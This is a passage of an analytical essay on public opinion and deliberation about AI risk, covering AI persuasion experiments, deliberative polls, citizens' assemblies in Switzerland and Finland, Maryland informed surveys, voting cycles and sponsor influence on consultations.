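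The evidence of backlash is weak. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* suggests that such comparisons might provoke people who care about the other threats or find the comparison implausible, but says its data do not make clear whether this happens.

Longer engagement can move people further, though it is hard to tell whether they have learned something or deferred to the speaker. In March 2026 Harvard hosted a talk, a two-sided conversation and questions about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after the event. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered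 it. Among self-described experts, none raised it and 20 per cent lowered it. The median estimate afterwards was 70 per cent.

People who attend such an event are not typical, there was no comparison group, and Nate Soares co-wrote the book. The pattern would fit equally well if newcomers were learning what experts already knew or if they tend to adopt the first detailed account they hear. In the second case, an optimistic speaker might have moved them the other way.

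AI can now make a danger feel personal. *The As-If Machine* (2026) reports an experiment on science funding in which 333 people spent about six minutes writing a story with an AI about delayed medical care in their own lives. Others read about a girl whose cancer was cured, or wrote with the AI about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. According to the paper's subtitle, such stories "make distant policy risks feel close". That could help people grasp a consequence they had ignored, but a story can feel just as close when the event is unlikely. The same tool could write about a reader's death in an AI catastrophe, or about her death from a disease that AI would have cured if its development had not been paused.

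### AI as a persuader

AI can also argue a case directly, and it now does so better than skilled humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that first appeared in June, reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a human or an AI. The table shows how many points the human persuaders moved participants, compared with people who chatted about a non-political topic, and how many more points AI moved them.

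| Human persuaders | Shift achieved (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions, chose the topics, and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Coaching that let them practise against the AI narrowed the AI's lead but did not remove it. In the fourth experiment, which tested behaviour, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while canvassers whose firm had raised money for the charity raised it by 7 pence.

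The AI outperformed coached debaters mainly by saying more. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, or roughly one every 23 seconds. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the debaters. Evidence for the fear that AI will exploit each person's psychological weaknesses is less consistent. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews conflicting findings on personalised messages, with one study reporting a significant advantage and another only a small one.

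In these experiments, inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart. Whether people felt that their partner had made things up had almost no relation to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate. So although supplying facts looks like the most respectful way to change someone's mind, a person who has heard nothing but arguments can feel well informed without having based her judgement on true information.

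When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. An effect that small would rarely decide an outcome on its own, but a campaign could hold its conversations in the week before a vote, or repeat them. The campaign would first have to get people to take part, and participants in these experiments were paid to do so.

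None of the experiments concerned AI policy, where the conflict of interest would be greatest. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies that build persuasive models could gain influence by deciding which positions the models argue for. If a citizen asks a chatbot whether governments should slow AI down, the company that built it has a stake in the answer. She may get an honest answer, but she can't easily check whether it is honest.

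One defence is to warn people first. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), some participants saw a general warning before an AI tried to change their views, and in one study another group also learned about the AI's specific motives. The intervention helped protect against persuasion, but that is not the same as improving people's judgement. A warning could protect people by making them distrust everything an AI tells them, including true claims about the dangers of AI. Slowing the conversation down would give people time to check what they hear, but it would also delay them in learning about a danger that might be urgent.

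## What public deliberation produces

Unlike an ordinary poll, public deliberation gives people time, balanced information and a chance to argue with each other before asking for their views. Universities, foundations and companies have tried this with AI. Participants often changed their minds, and in some cases their views moved closer together. But few of these events dealt with catastrophic risk, and none of the main ones obliged a government or a company to act on the results.

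### From recruitment to report

The political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll in 1988. Researchers first survey the opinions of a random sample of the public. The participants then read a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal, discuss it in small groups, and question a panel of experts who disagree with each other. At the end they answer the original questions again individually, so no group has to reach a verdict.

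A control group answers both rounds of questions without deliberating. If support for audits rises from 60 to 72 per cent among the participants and from 60 to 65 per cent in the control group, news and other outside events probably account for 5 points of the participants' 12-point rise, and deliberation for the other 7.

Fishkin says the method overcomes "rational ignorance", according to democracy.community. One voter among millions has little reason to study an AI bill, because her vote will almost certainly not decide anything. She has more reason to study it in a group of ten, where what she says matters. On Stanford University's online platform, software moderates these groups. It limits speakers to 45 seconds at a time, prompts quiet people to speak and can step in when people become uncivil.

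A citizens' assembly usually brings together fewer people for longer, and they write recommendations together. The Swiss technical university EPFL held one in November 2025 for the French-speaking part of the country. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the organisers asked 7,000 randomly selected people to fill in a questionnaire and say whether they would attend for four days. A weighted random draw then picked 40 of the volunteers, so that the group would resemble the population in age, sex, education and politics. In the table, the political right means people who placed themselves at 8 to 10 on a scale from 0 to 10.

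| Stage | People | With higher education | On the political right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received a letter | 7,000 | – | – |
| Answered the questionnaire | 734 | 44.0% | 11.2% |
| Volunteered for four days | 177 | 49.2% | 6.8% |
| Took part | 40 | 37.5% | 8.1% |

Highly educated people were more likely to volunteer and right-wing people less likely. The draw corrected some of this imbalance but could not correct for differences nobody had measured. Nine in ten people never answered the letter, perhaps because they cared less about AI or felt they knew too little.

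On the first weekend, the 40 participants heard from experts and two members of parliament, and sorted their concerns into eight clusters. On the second weekend, they narrowed these to five issues and drafted proposals in groups. The whole assembly then debated the drafts, voted on which to keep, and edited the wording.

Online opinion-mapping reaches many more people but involves much less discussion. In September 2025 Sitra, a Finnish public innovation fund, and the consultancy Reaktor invited people to give their views on AI in public services on the platform Voxit. Participants could agree with, disagree with or skip short statements, and propose their own. Software grouped people who had voted alike and identified the statements that united or divided them. The 6,429 participants cast 352,929 votes on 194 statements, most of which citizens had written. Participants did not question experts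 or talk face to face, so the method shows where opinion divides but not whether discussion would change it.

Researchers at the University of Maryland use a "policymaking simulation" (Program for Public Consultation, 2024), a method between a poll and a deliberation. People answer alone and online, but they read a briefing and rate strong arguments on both sides before making a recommendation.

### Agreement or better-ordered disagreement

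Dryzek and Niemeyer think deliberation can produce meta-consensus, in which opponents respect each other's values or beliefs, or agree on what the options are and how they differ, such as in strictness. They do not expect it to make everyone want the same policy. They call agreement about the options "preference meta-consensus".

Preference meta-consensus can determine whether a vote has a clear winner. Suppose three equal groups of citizens are choosing between no new rules (N), audits (A) and a moratorium on training larger models (M). They rank the options as follows:

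- Sceptics: N > A > M
- Moderates: A > M > N
- Alarmed citizens: M > N > A

The alarmed citizens rank audits (A) last because they think audits would only create a false sense of security. Sceptics and alarmed citizens prefer N to A, sceptics and moderates prefer A to M, and moderates and alarmed citizens prefer M to N. These majority preferences form a cycle, so whichever option wins, two-thirds of the citizens would have preferred a particular alternative.

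The order of voting then decides the result. If the chair puts N against A first, N wins and then loses to M. If she starts with A against M, the final winner is N, and if she starts with M against N, it is A. She can make any of the three win by leaving it until the last vote.

Suppose that, after discussion, the alarmed citizens come to think audits would at least expose some dangerous faults. Their ranking becomes M > A > N.

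| Contest | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| N against A | N wins | A wins |
| A against M | A wins | A wins |
| M against N | M wins | M wins |

Audits now beat both other options, whatever the order of the votes. Yet no group has changed its first choice, and each option is still the favourite of a third of the citizens. The citizens have come to agree only that audits lie between the other two options, and each group now prefers options closer to its own favourite. Such preferences are "single-peaked". The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majorities cannot go in a circle when everyone's preferences are single-peaked along the same line.

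*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin, Fishkin and McLean, 2013) tested whether this happens in practice. It used data from deliberative polls to measure the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted a single line. In the invented example, that share rises from two-thirds to everyone. The share also rose in the real polls, most on less salient issues and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. Agreement on which option was best did not generally increase.

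Most people still pay little attention to AI as an issue, so deliberation might help to structure their disagreements about it. It would probably help less with disagreements about data centres, which many people now feel strongly about.

However, a clear winner can still be a bad policy. If audits do create a false sense of security, the discussion has led the citizens to a worse decision. Discussion could also create a circle where there was none, by persuading citizens who had ranked audits second that audits are useless.

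Even so, a change in second choices can decide whether a bill passes. The 70 senators who wanted audits could not pass a bill because they split evenly over whether to override state laws. If either half came to prefer the other's version to no law, that version would have 70 votes, even if no senator changed their mind about state laws or how dangerous AI is.

### What people concluded about AI

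In *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* (2024), Baobao Zhang gave a common reason for consulting the public. She wrote that a few powerful people make the key decisions about AI behind closed doors, although those decisions affect billions. Her team ran what she described as the first national public assembly on AI governance in the United States. The table lists the main consultations since then and an earlier forum that Meta sponsored.

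| Consultation | Participants | Subject | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's forum, results published in 2024 | 1,545 in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US | How chatbots should behave | Not a main topic |
| Maryland survey, July–August 2025 | 1,202 US adults | Six proposals for regulation | In the briefing; one proposal on autonomous weapons |
| Finnish discussion, September 2025 | 6,429 | AI in public services | Not a main topic |
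| Colorado poll, October 2025 | 202 across the US and 52 in Colorado | Algorithms that make decisions about people | Not a main topic |
| Industry forum, November 2025 | 503 in the US and India | AI agents | Not a main topic |
| Swiss assembly, November 2025 | 40 | Issues the participants chose | In general terms |
| Maryland survey, February 2026 | 2,509 US adults | Seven proposals for regulation | A treaty on large-scale AI |
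| Global Dialogues, round 9 | 1,103 in 69 countries | AI's role in democracy | Not a main topic |

In several events, people grew more favourable to AI as they learned about it. Stanford CDDRL, the university's centre on democracy and development, reports this change in Meta's forum, especially among people who had known little about AI. The participants deliberated in 166 small groups, and each country had a control group. Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues, including Fishkin, held a deliberative poll on using AI to decide where refugees should live, which unemployed people need help and who should get parole. Participants also became more supportive than a control group. In Switzerland, 39 of the 40 participants completed a final questionnaire, reporting on average a more favourable view of AI than before.

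After the event at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, most newcomers thought AI more dangerous than before, which counts against the explanation that people fear AI less once they understand it. Learning how AI could help a parole board is different from learning how it could kill everyone. Even when a control group shows that an event changed people's minds, the briefing may have been unfair.

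Deliberation also narrowed some differences. In Meta's forum, people who used AI and people who did not ended up with more similar attitudes. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) found that when participants expressed support for a proposal during discussion, their group's opinion tended to move towards it, especially when they justified their view well. Making a new argument was not associated with a larger shift. These results are consistent with people responding to good reasons, but they are correlations, and a popular view may also attract the best speakers.

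People often accepted AI on certain conditions. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants in the November 2025 forum favoured AI agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about using them for medical or financial ones. They became open to riskier uses if the agent protected their privacy or had to ask for approval before completing an action. A sceptic and an enthusiast could both support an approval rule, because it lets each decide how much to use the agent.

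The Finnish discussion shows how far such agreement extends. The software sorted participants into a cautious group of 3,799 and a positive group of 868. Most of the remaining participants had cast too few votes to classify. The table gives the percentage of each group that agreed with some of the statements.

| Statement (shortened) | Positive | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Someone must regularly assess whether AI is useful | 93 | 95 |
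| A human must always answer for an AI system's mistakes | 82 | 95 |
| All data processing must take place within the EU | 83 | 82 |
| AI may help assess who needs health care if a human makes the final decision | 89 | 52 |
| AI must not make decisions affecting livelihood, legal protection or health | 45 | 90 |
| I would give a public-service AI my personal data to get services more easily | 69 | 9 |

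Both groups want humans to remain responsible, but they disagree about what AI should be allowed to do under human supervision. A law requiring a responsible official would satisfy most people in each group, but a ban on automated decisions would not. The combined total hides this disagreement. About 77 per cent of votes across the two groups supported keeping AI out of decisions about livelihood, legal protection and health, but fewer than half of the positive group agreed.

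The number of groups also depends on the method. An analyst who re-examined the same data found three groups: 38 per cent optimists, 38 per cent sceptics and 24 per cent "critical adopters", who use AI but want strong rules. Sitra nevertheless concluded that polarisation was low, and the statements on safety and human responsibility support that.

### What informed surveys add

In the Maryland survey of 2025, respondents considered whether the government should test AI systems before anyone uses them for decisions on matters such as loans, jobs or medical treatment. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows that each of the five arguments in favour convinced between 77 and 84 per cent of respondents, and each of the five against convinced between 59 and 69 per cent. At least 43 per cent must have found both the first argument for testing and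 the first argument against it convincing. In the end, 79 per cent supported the proposal and 20 per cent opposed it.

Most respondents in the survey took arguments about costs, bureaucracy and lost innovation seriously and supported testing anyway. This answers one objection to ordinary polls, that support for regulation would collapse once people heard those arguments. However, the researchers did not ask for respondents' opinions beforehand, so the survey cannot show how many people's views the arguments changed.

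Respondents also rated how acceptable the proposal was from 0 to 10, with 5 meaning "just tolerable". Only 15 per cent rated it below 5, so some of the 20 per cent who opposed mandatory tests could tolerate them. Opponents who can tolerate a law have less reason to campaign for its repeal.

The partisan gap also nearly disappeared. *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, from the Program for Public Consultation, found that 84 per cent of Republicans and 81 per cent of Democrats supported mandatory testing. When Annenberg asked whether the government had done too little to regulate AI, the gap was 22 points. A general question about government may remind people of their party's philosophy, while a specific test for a specific kind of system gives them something else to judge. The proposals also had an advantage that a real bill would soon lose, because respondents were not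 told which party supported them.

Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) reports that 77 per cent of a new national sample supported a treaty to regulate large-scale AI programs in February 2026, including 82 per cent of Democrats and 78 per cent of Republicans. In the Fox survey three months later, most Republicans and most Democrats took opposite sides on whether to coordinate AI regulation with other countries. The Fox survey offered acting independently as an alternative, which the treaty question did not. A treaty might therefore lose many Republican supporters once its opponents described it as a loss of independence.

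The Maryland team announced that majorities of both parties agreed on 106 policies, on AI and many other subjects. But it had chosen the questions because they had won support from both parties in earlier surveys, so the number shows that this agreement persisted but doesn't measure how much the parties agree in general.

### Catastrophic risk on the agenda

The Swiss assembly could have chosen catastrophic risk as one of its issues. In the questionnaire beforehand, 63 per cent of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable. The participants summed up their attitude as "AI, good servant, bad master" and called for limits on AI's ability to make decisions autonomously. But none of their final proposals specifically addressed losing control of AI. The proposals covered topics such as a federal AI office, retraining, labels for human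 work and cybercrime.

Participants may have preferred problems that Swiss politicians could act on. The information they received may also have mattered. The main introductory talk covered AI's history, how it works, the resources it needs, open models and Swiss initiatives, and people who hear little about a danger are unlikely to write detailed proposals on it.

The briefing in the 2025 Maryland survey included both some experts' fear of uncontrollable AI and others' view that this fear was exaggerated, but the proposals that followed covered decision-making systems, deepfakes and autonomous weapons. The Finnish organisers rejected many statements about AI's wider effects on society to keep the discussion on public services. More than half of those who voted on several statements about AI's opportunities wanted to talk about those opportunities more and not get stuck in "horror scenarios".

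Catastrophic risk is also harder to present fairly, because there is so little direct evidence that participants' estimates may depend largely on which experts the organisers invite. Suppose one expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent and another puts it at 0.1 per cent. A participant who trusts both equally might settle on about 10 per cent. If the organisers add a third expert who says 2 per cent, the average falls to about 7 per cent, although nobody has learned anything new about AI.

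Organisers could reduce this problem by asking citizens for conditional judgements instead of a forecast. An assembly could help write the emergency rules that Scarry recommends, for example by considering which audit findings would justify a temporary moratorium. Citizens know as much as experts about how much risk they are willing to bear and whom they trust with emergency powers.

### Sponsors, organisers and experts

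Companies with an interest in AI paid for or took part in several of these events. Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft were involved in the November 2025 forum on agents. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *AI Wearables* reports that Meta also worked with Stanford on a later forum about wearable AI devices, which had 550 participants. A sponsor can benefit from the choice of questions without falsifying anything. In Meta's chatbot forum, participants discussed whether chatbots should resemble humans and whether users should be able to have romantic relationships with them. Both questions presuppose that companies will keep building chatbots.

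In the invented vote, leaving out one option could mislead readers. Audits beat both rivals after the discussion, but an organiser who left audits off the agenda could still truthfully report a two-to-one majority for a moratorium. If she left out the moratorium instead, she could report a two-to-one majority for audits, and readers would not know that a third of the citizens wanted something stricter.

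A university that organises an assembly may also have an interest in its results. The EPFL AI Center organised the Swiss assembly and paid for part of it, and the centre's Marcel Salathé was the main expert speaker. In one of its proposals, the assembly called for lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL among the examples. This does not show that anyone steered the participants. They rated EPFL's neutrality 9.8 out of 11, and respondents to the earlier questionnaire trusted universities more than any other institution to develop AI responsibly. But participants could not judge the neutrality of anything the organisers left out.

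Critics use "citizenwashing" for consultations that make a decision look democratic without giving the public any influence over it. After the forum on agents, Cohere's chief AI officer said the results "underscore the importance of our key focus areas". If a company finds that the public supports what it was already doing, an outsider can't tell whether it would have listened to a different answer. A company could answer this criticism by promising beforehand to respond publicly to every result and to explain any it rejects.

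Organisers can limit bias. At the forum on agents, the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Collective Intelligence Project and academics from two Indian institutions checked the briefing for balance and accuracy. Opponents can also write the questions together. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* describes a survey on California's vetoed bill. The institute worked out the survey's wording with an economist who opposed the bill, and more than six in ten voters still supported it. That was an ordinary poll, but the two sides of a debate about catastrophic risk could jointly write a briefing for citizens.

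Organisers can also choose a subject on which participants have knowledge that experts lack. For *Deliberating the Algorithmic Future* (2026), researchers asked a citizens' jury in Brussels to consider an AI system that would distribute electricity during shortages. Residents know what losing power would mean for their own households, but they have no comparable experience of a superintelligent system.

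### Whether discussion drives groups apart

Cass Sunstein argues in *The Law of Group Polarization* that after discussion, members of a group usually hold a more extreme version of the view that most of them already held. They hear more arguments for that view than against it, they want the others to think well of them, and agreement makes them more confident.

For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie assembled small groups of residents from liberal Boulder, Colorado, and separate groups from conservative Colorado Springs. The groups discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Most Boulder groups became more liberal and most Colorado Springs groups more conservative, and differences of opinion within the groups shrank.

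Fishkin replies that deliberative polls mix people with different views, give them both sides' arguments and do not ask groups for a verdict. With Alice Siu, Larry Diamond and Norman Bradburn, he brought together more than 500 American voters for a long weekend to discuss five divisive issues. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021) reports that Democrats and Republicans moved closer on policy, compared with a control group, and disliked each other less.

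Random selection may not be enough to mix opinions about AI, because one side is so much larger. Only 8 per cent of Americans told Annenberg that the government had done too much to regulate AI. If organisers formed groups of ten at random, about 43 per cent of the groups would contain nobody with that view. Participants in those groups would encounter it only in the briefing or from the experts. Organisers could place at least one person who holds the view in each group, but that person would face nine people who disagreed.

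Small samples also limit what an event can show. For the poll on Colorado's law, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists 202 national participants with a control group of 273, and 52 Colorado participants with a control group of 67. If opinion was evenly split, a single comparison between participants and controls would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points nationally and about 18 in Colorado. Comparing each person's answers before and after deliberation can reduce the error, but a moderate shift among Coloradans could still be due to chance.

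The 40 Swiss participants were far too few to estimate public opinion, but they were not asked to. An assembly can produce a good proposal even if its members are not perfectly representative, much as a jury can reach a sound verdict. However, an assembly cannot show that a majority of the public would support its proposal.

The Finnish discussion had the opposite weakness. It had thousands of participants, but more than 1,000 of them cast only one vote, and only about half cast more than 20. Sitra did not aim for a representative sample. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, follow Fishkin in describing this as a general problem. Organisers want broad participation, serious deliberation and political equality, but more of one often means less of another.

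### People who were not in the room

Even a perfect deliberative event changes very few voters' minds. According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), deliberative democrats think a decision's legitimacy comes from the quality of the reasoning behind it rather than from adding up preferences. On that view, an assembly's careful proposal may deserve more weight than a hasty majority vote. Waldron would object that nobody elected the 40 participants and that no one else got to vote on their proposal.

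Governments can answer this objection by giving the final decision to the public. In 2017, an Irish citizens' assembly recommended allowing abortion, which the constitution then banned in almost all cases. A parliamentary committee considered the recommendation, and 66 per cent of voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum. In British Columbia, an assembly of randomly selected citizens proposed a new voting system in 2004. It won nearly 58 per cent of the vote in a referendum, but the law required 60 per cent. Elected politicians had given both assemblies a specific question to answer. None of the consultations on AI had a similar process for turning recommendations into a decision.

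While 52 citizens were deliberating about Colorado's AI law, the governor was convening a working group whose plan became the basis of the law that replaced it. *Artificial intelligence working group agrees on framework to replace Colorado law* (Colorado Politics, 2026) cites a go-between who said the group's members spent hundreds of hours on discussion and negotiation. The members could deliver or withhold the support of businesses, unions and civil rights groups, whereas the citizens could only report what they thought.

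An assembly can also inform voters without making a decision. In Oregon, panels of about two dozen citizens have studied ballot measures and written a page of findings and arguments that the state sends to every household with its voters' guide. Communities that vote on a data centre could do the same, giving residents information written by neither the developer nor the opposing campaign.

Another possibility is for many more people to deliberate. In 2004, Bruce Ackerman and Fishkin proposed a national "Deliberation Day", when citizens would meet in small groups a few weeks before an election. Paying for so many moderators would be difficult. In *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation*, Fishkin and colleagues examined whether software could moderate the groups instead, and followed participants for a year to see whether deliberating influenced their votes in the midterm elections.

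Besides keeping time, AI could help people with different views find common ground. Tessler and colleagues discuss a system that uses a language model to do this. In a debate about AI, however, a company that supplied the model would have a stake in the result, and the model's draft statements could favour one side by leaving things out.

People seem more willing to use AI to find common ground than to base policy on what it finds. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that seeks public input on technology, asks people around the world to answer questions and vote on each other's ideas in its Global Dialogues. In the ninth round, 38 per cent said people should use AI to find common ground whenever it might be useful, but only 13.5 per cent would base new policies or rules on the results. The participants came from an online recruitment service and two-thirds were under 35, so older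 and less connected people may be more reluctant. Nearly half of participants said one of the main things stopping them from having a say in their community was that their view would not change anything.
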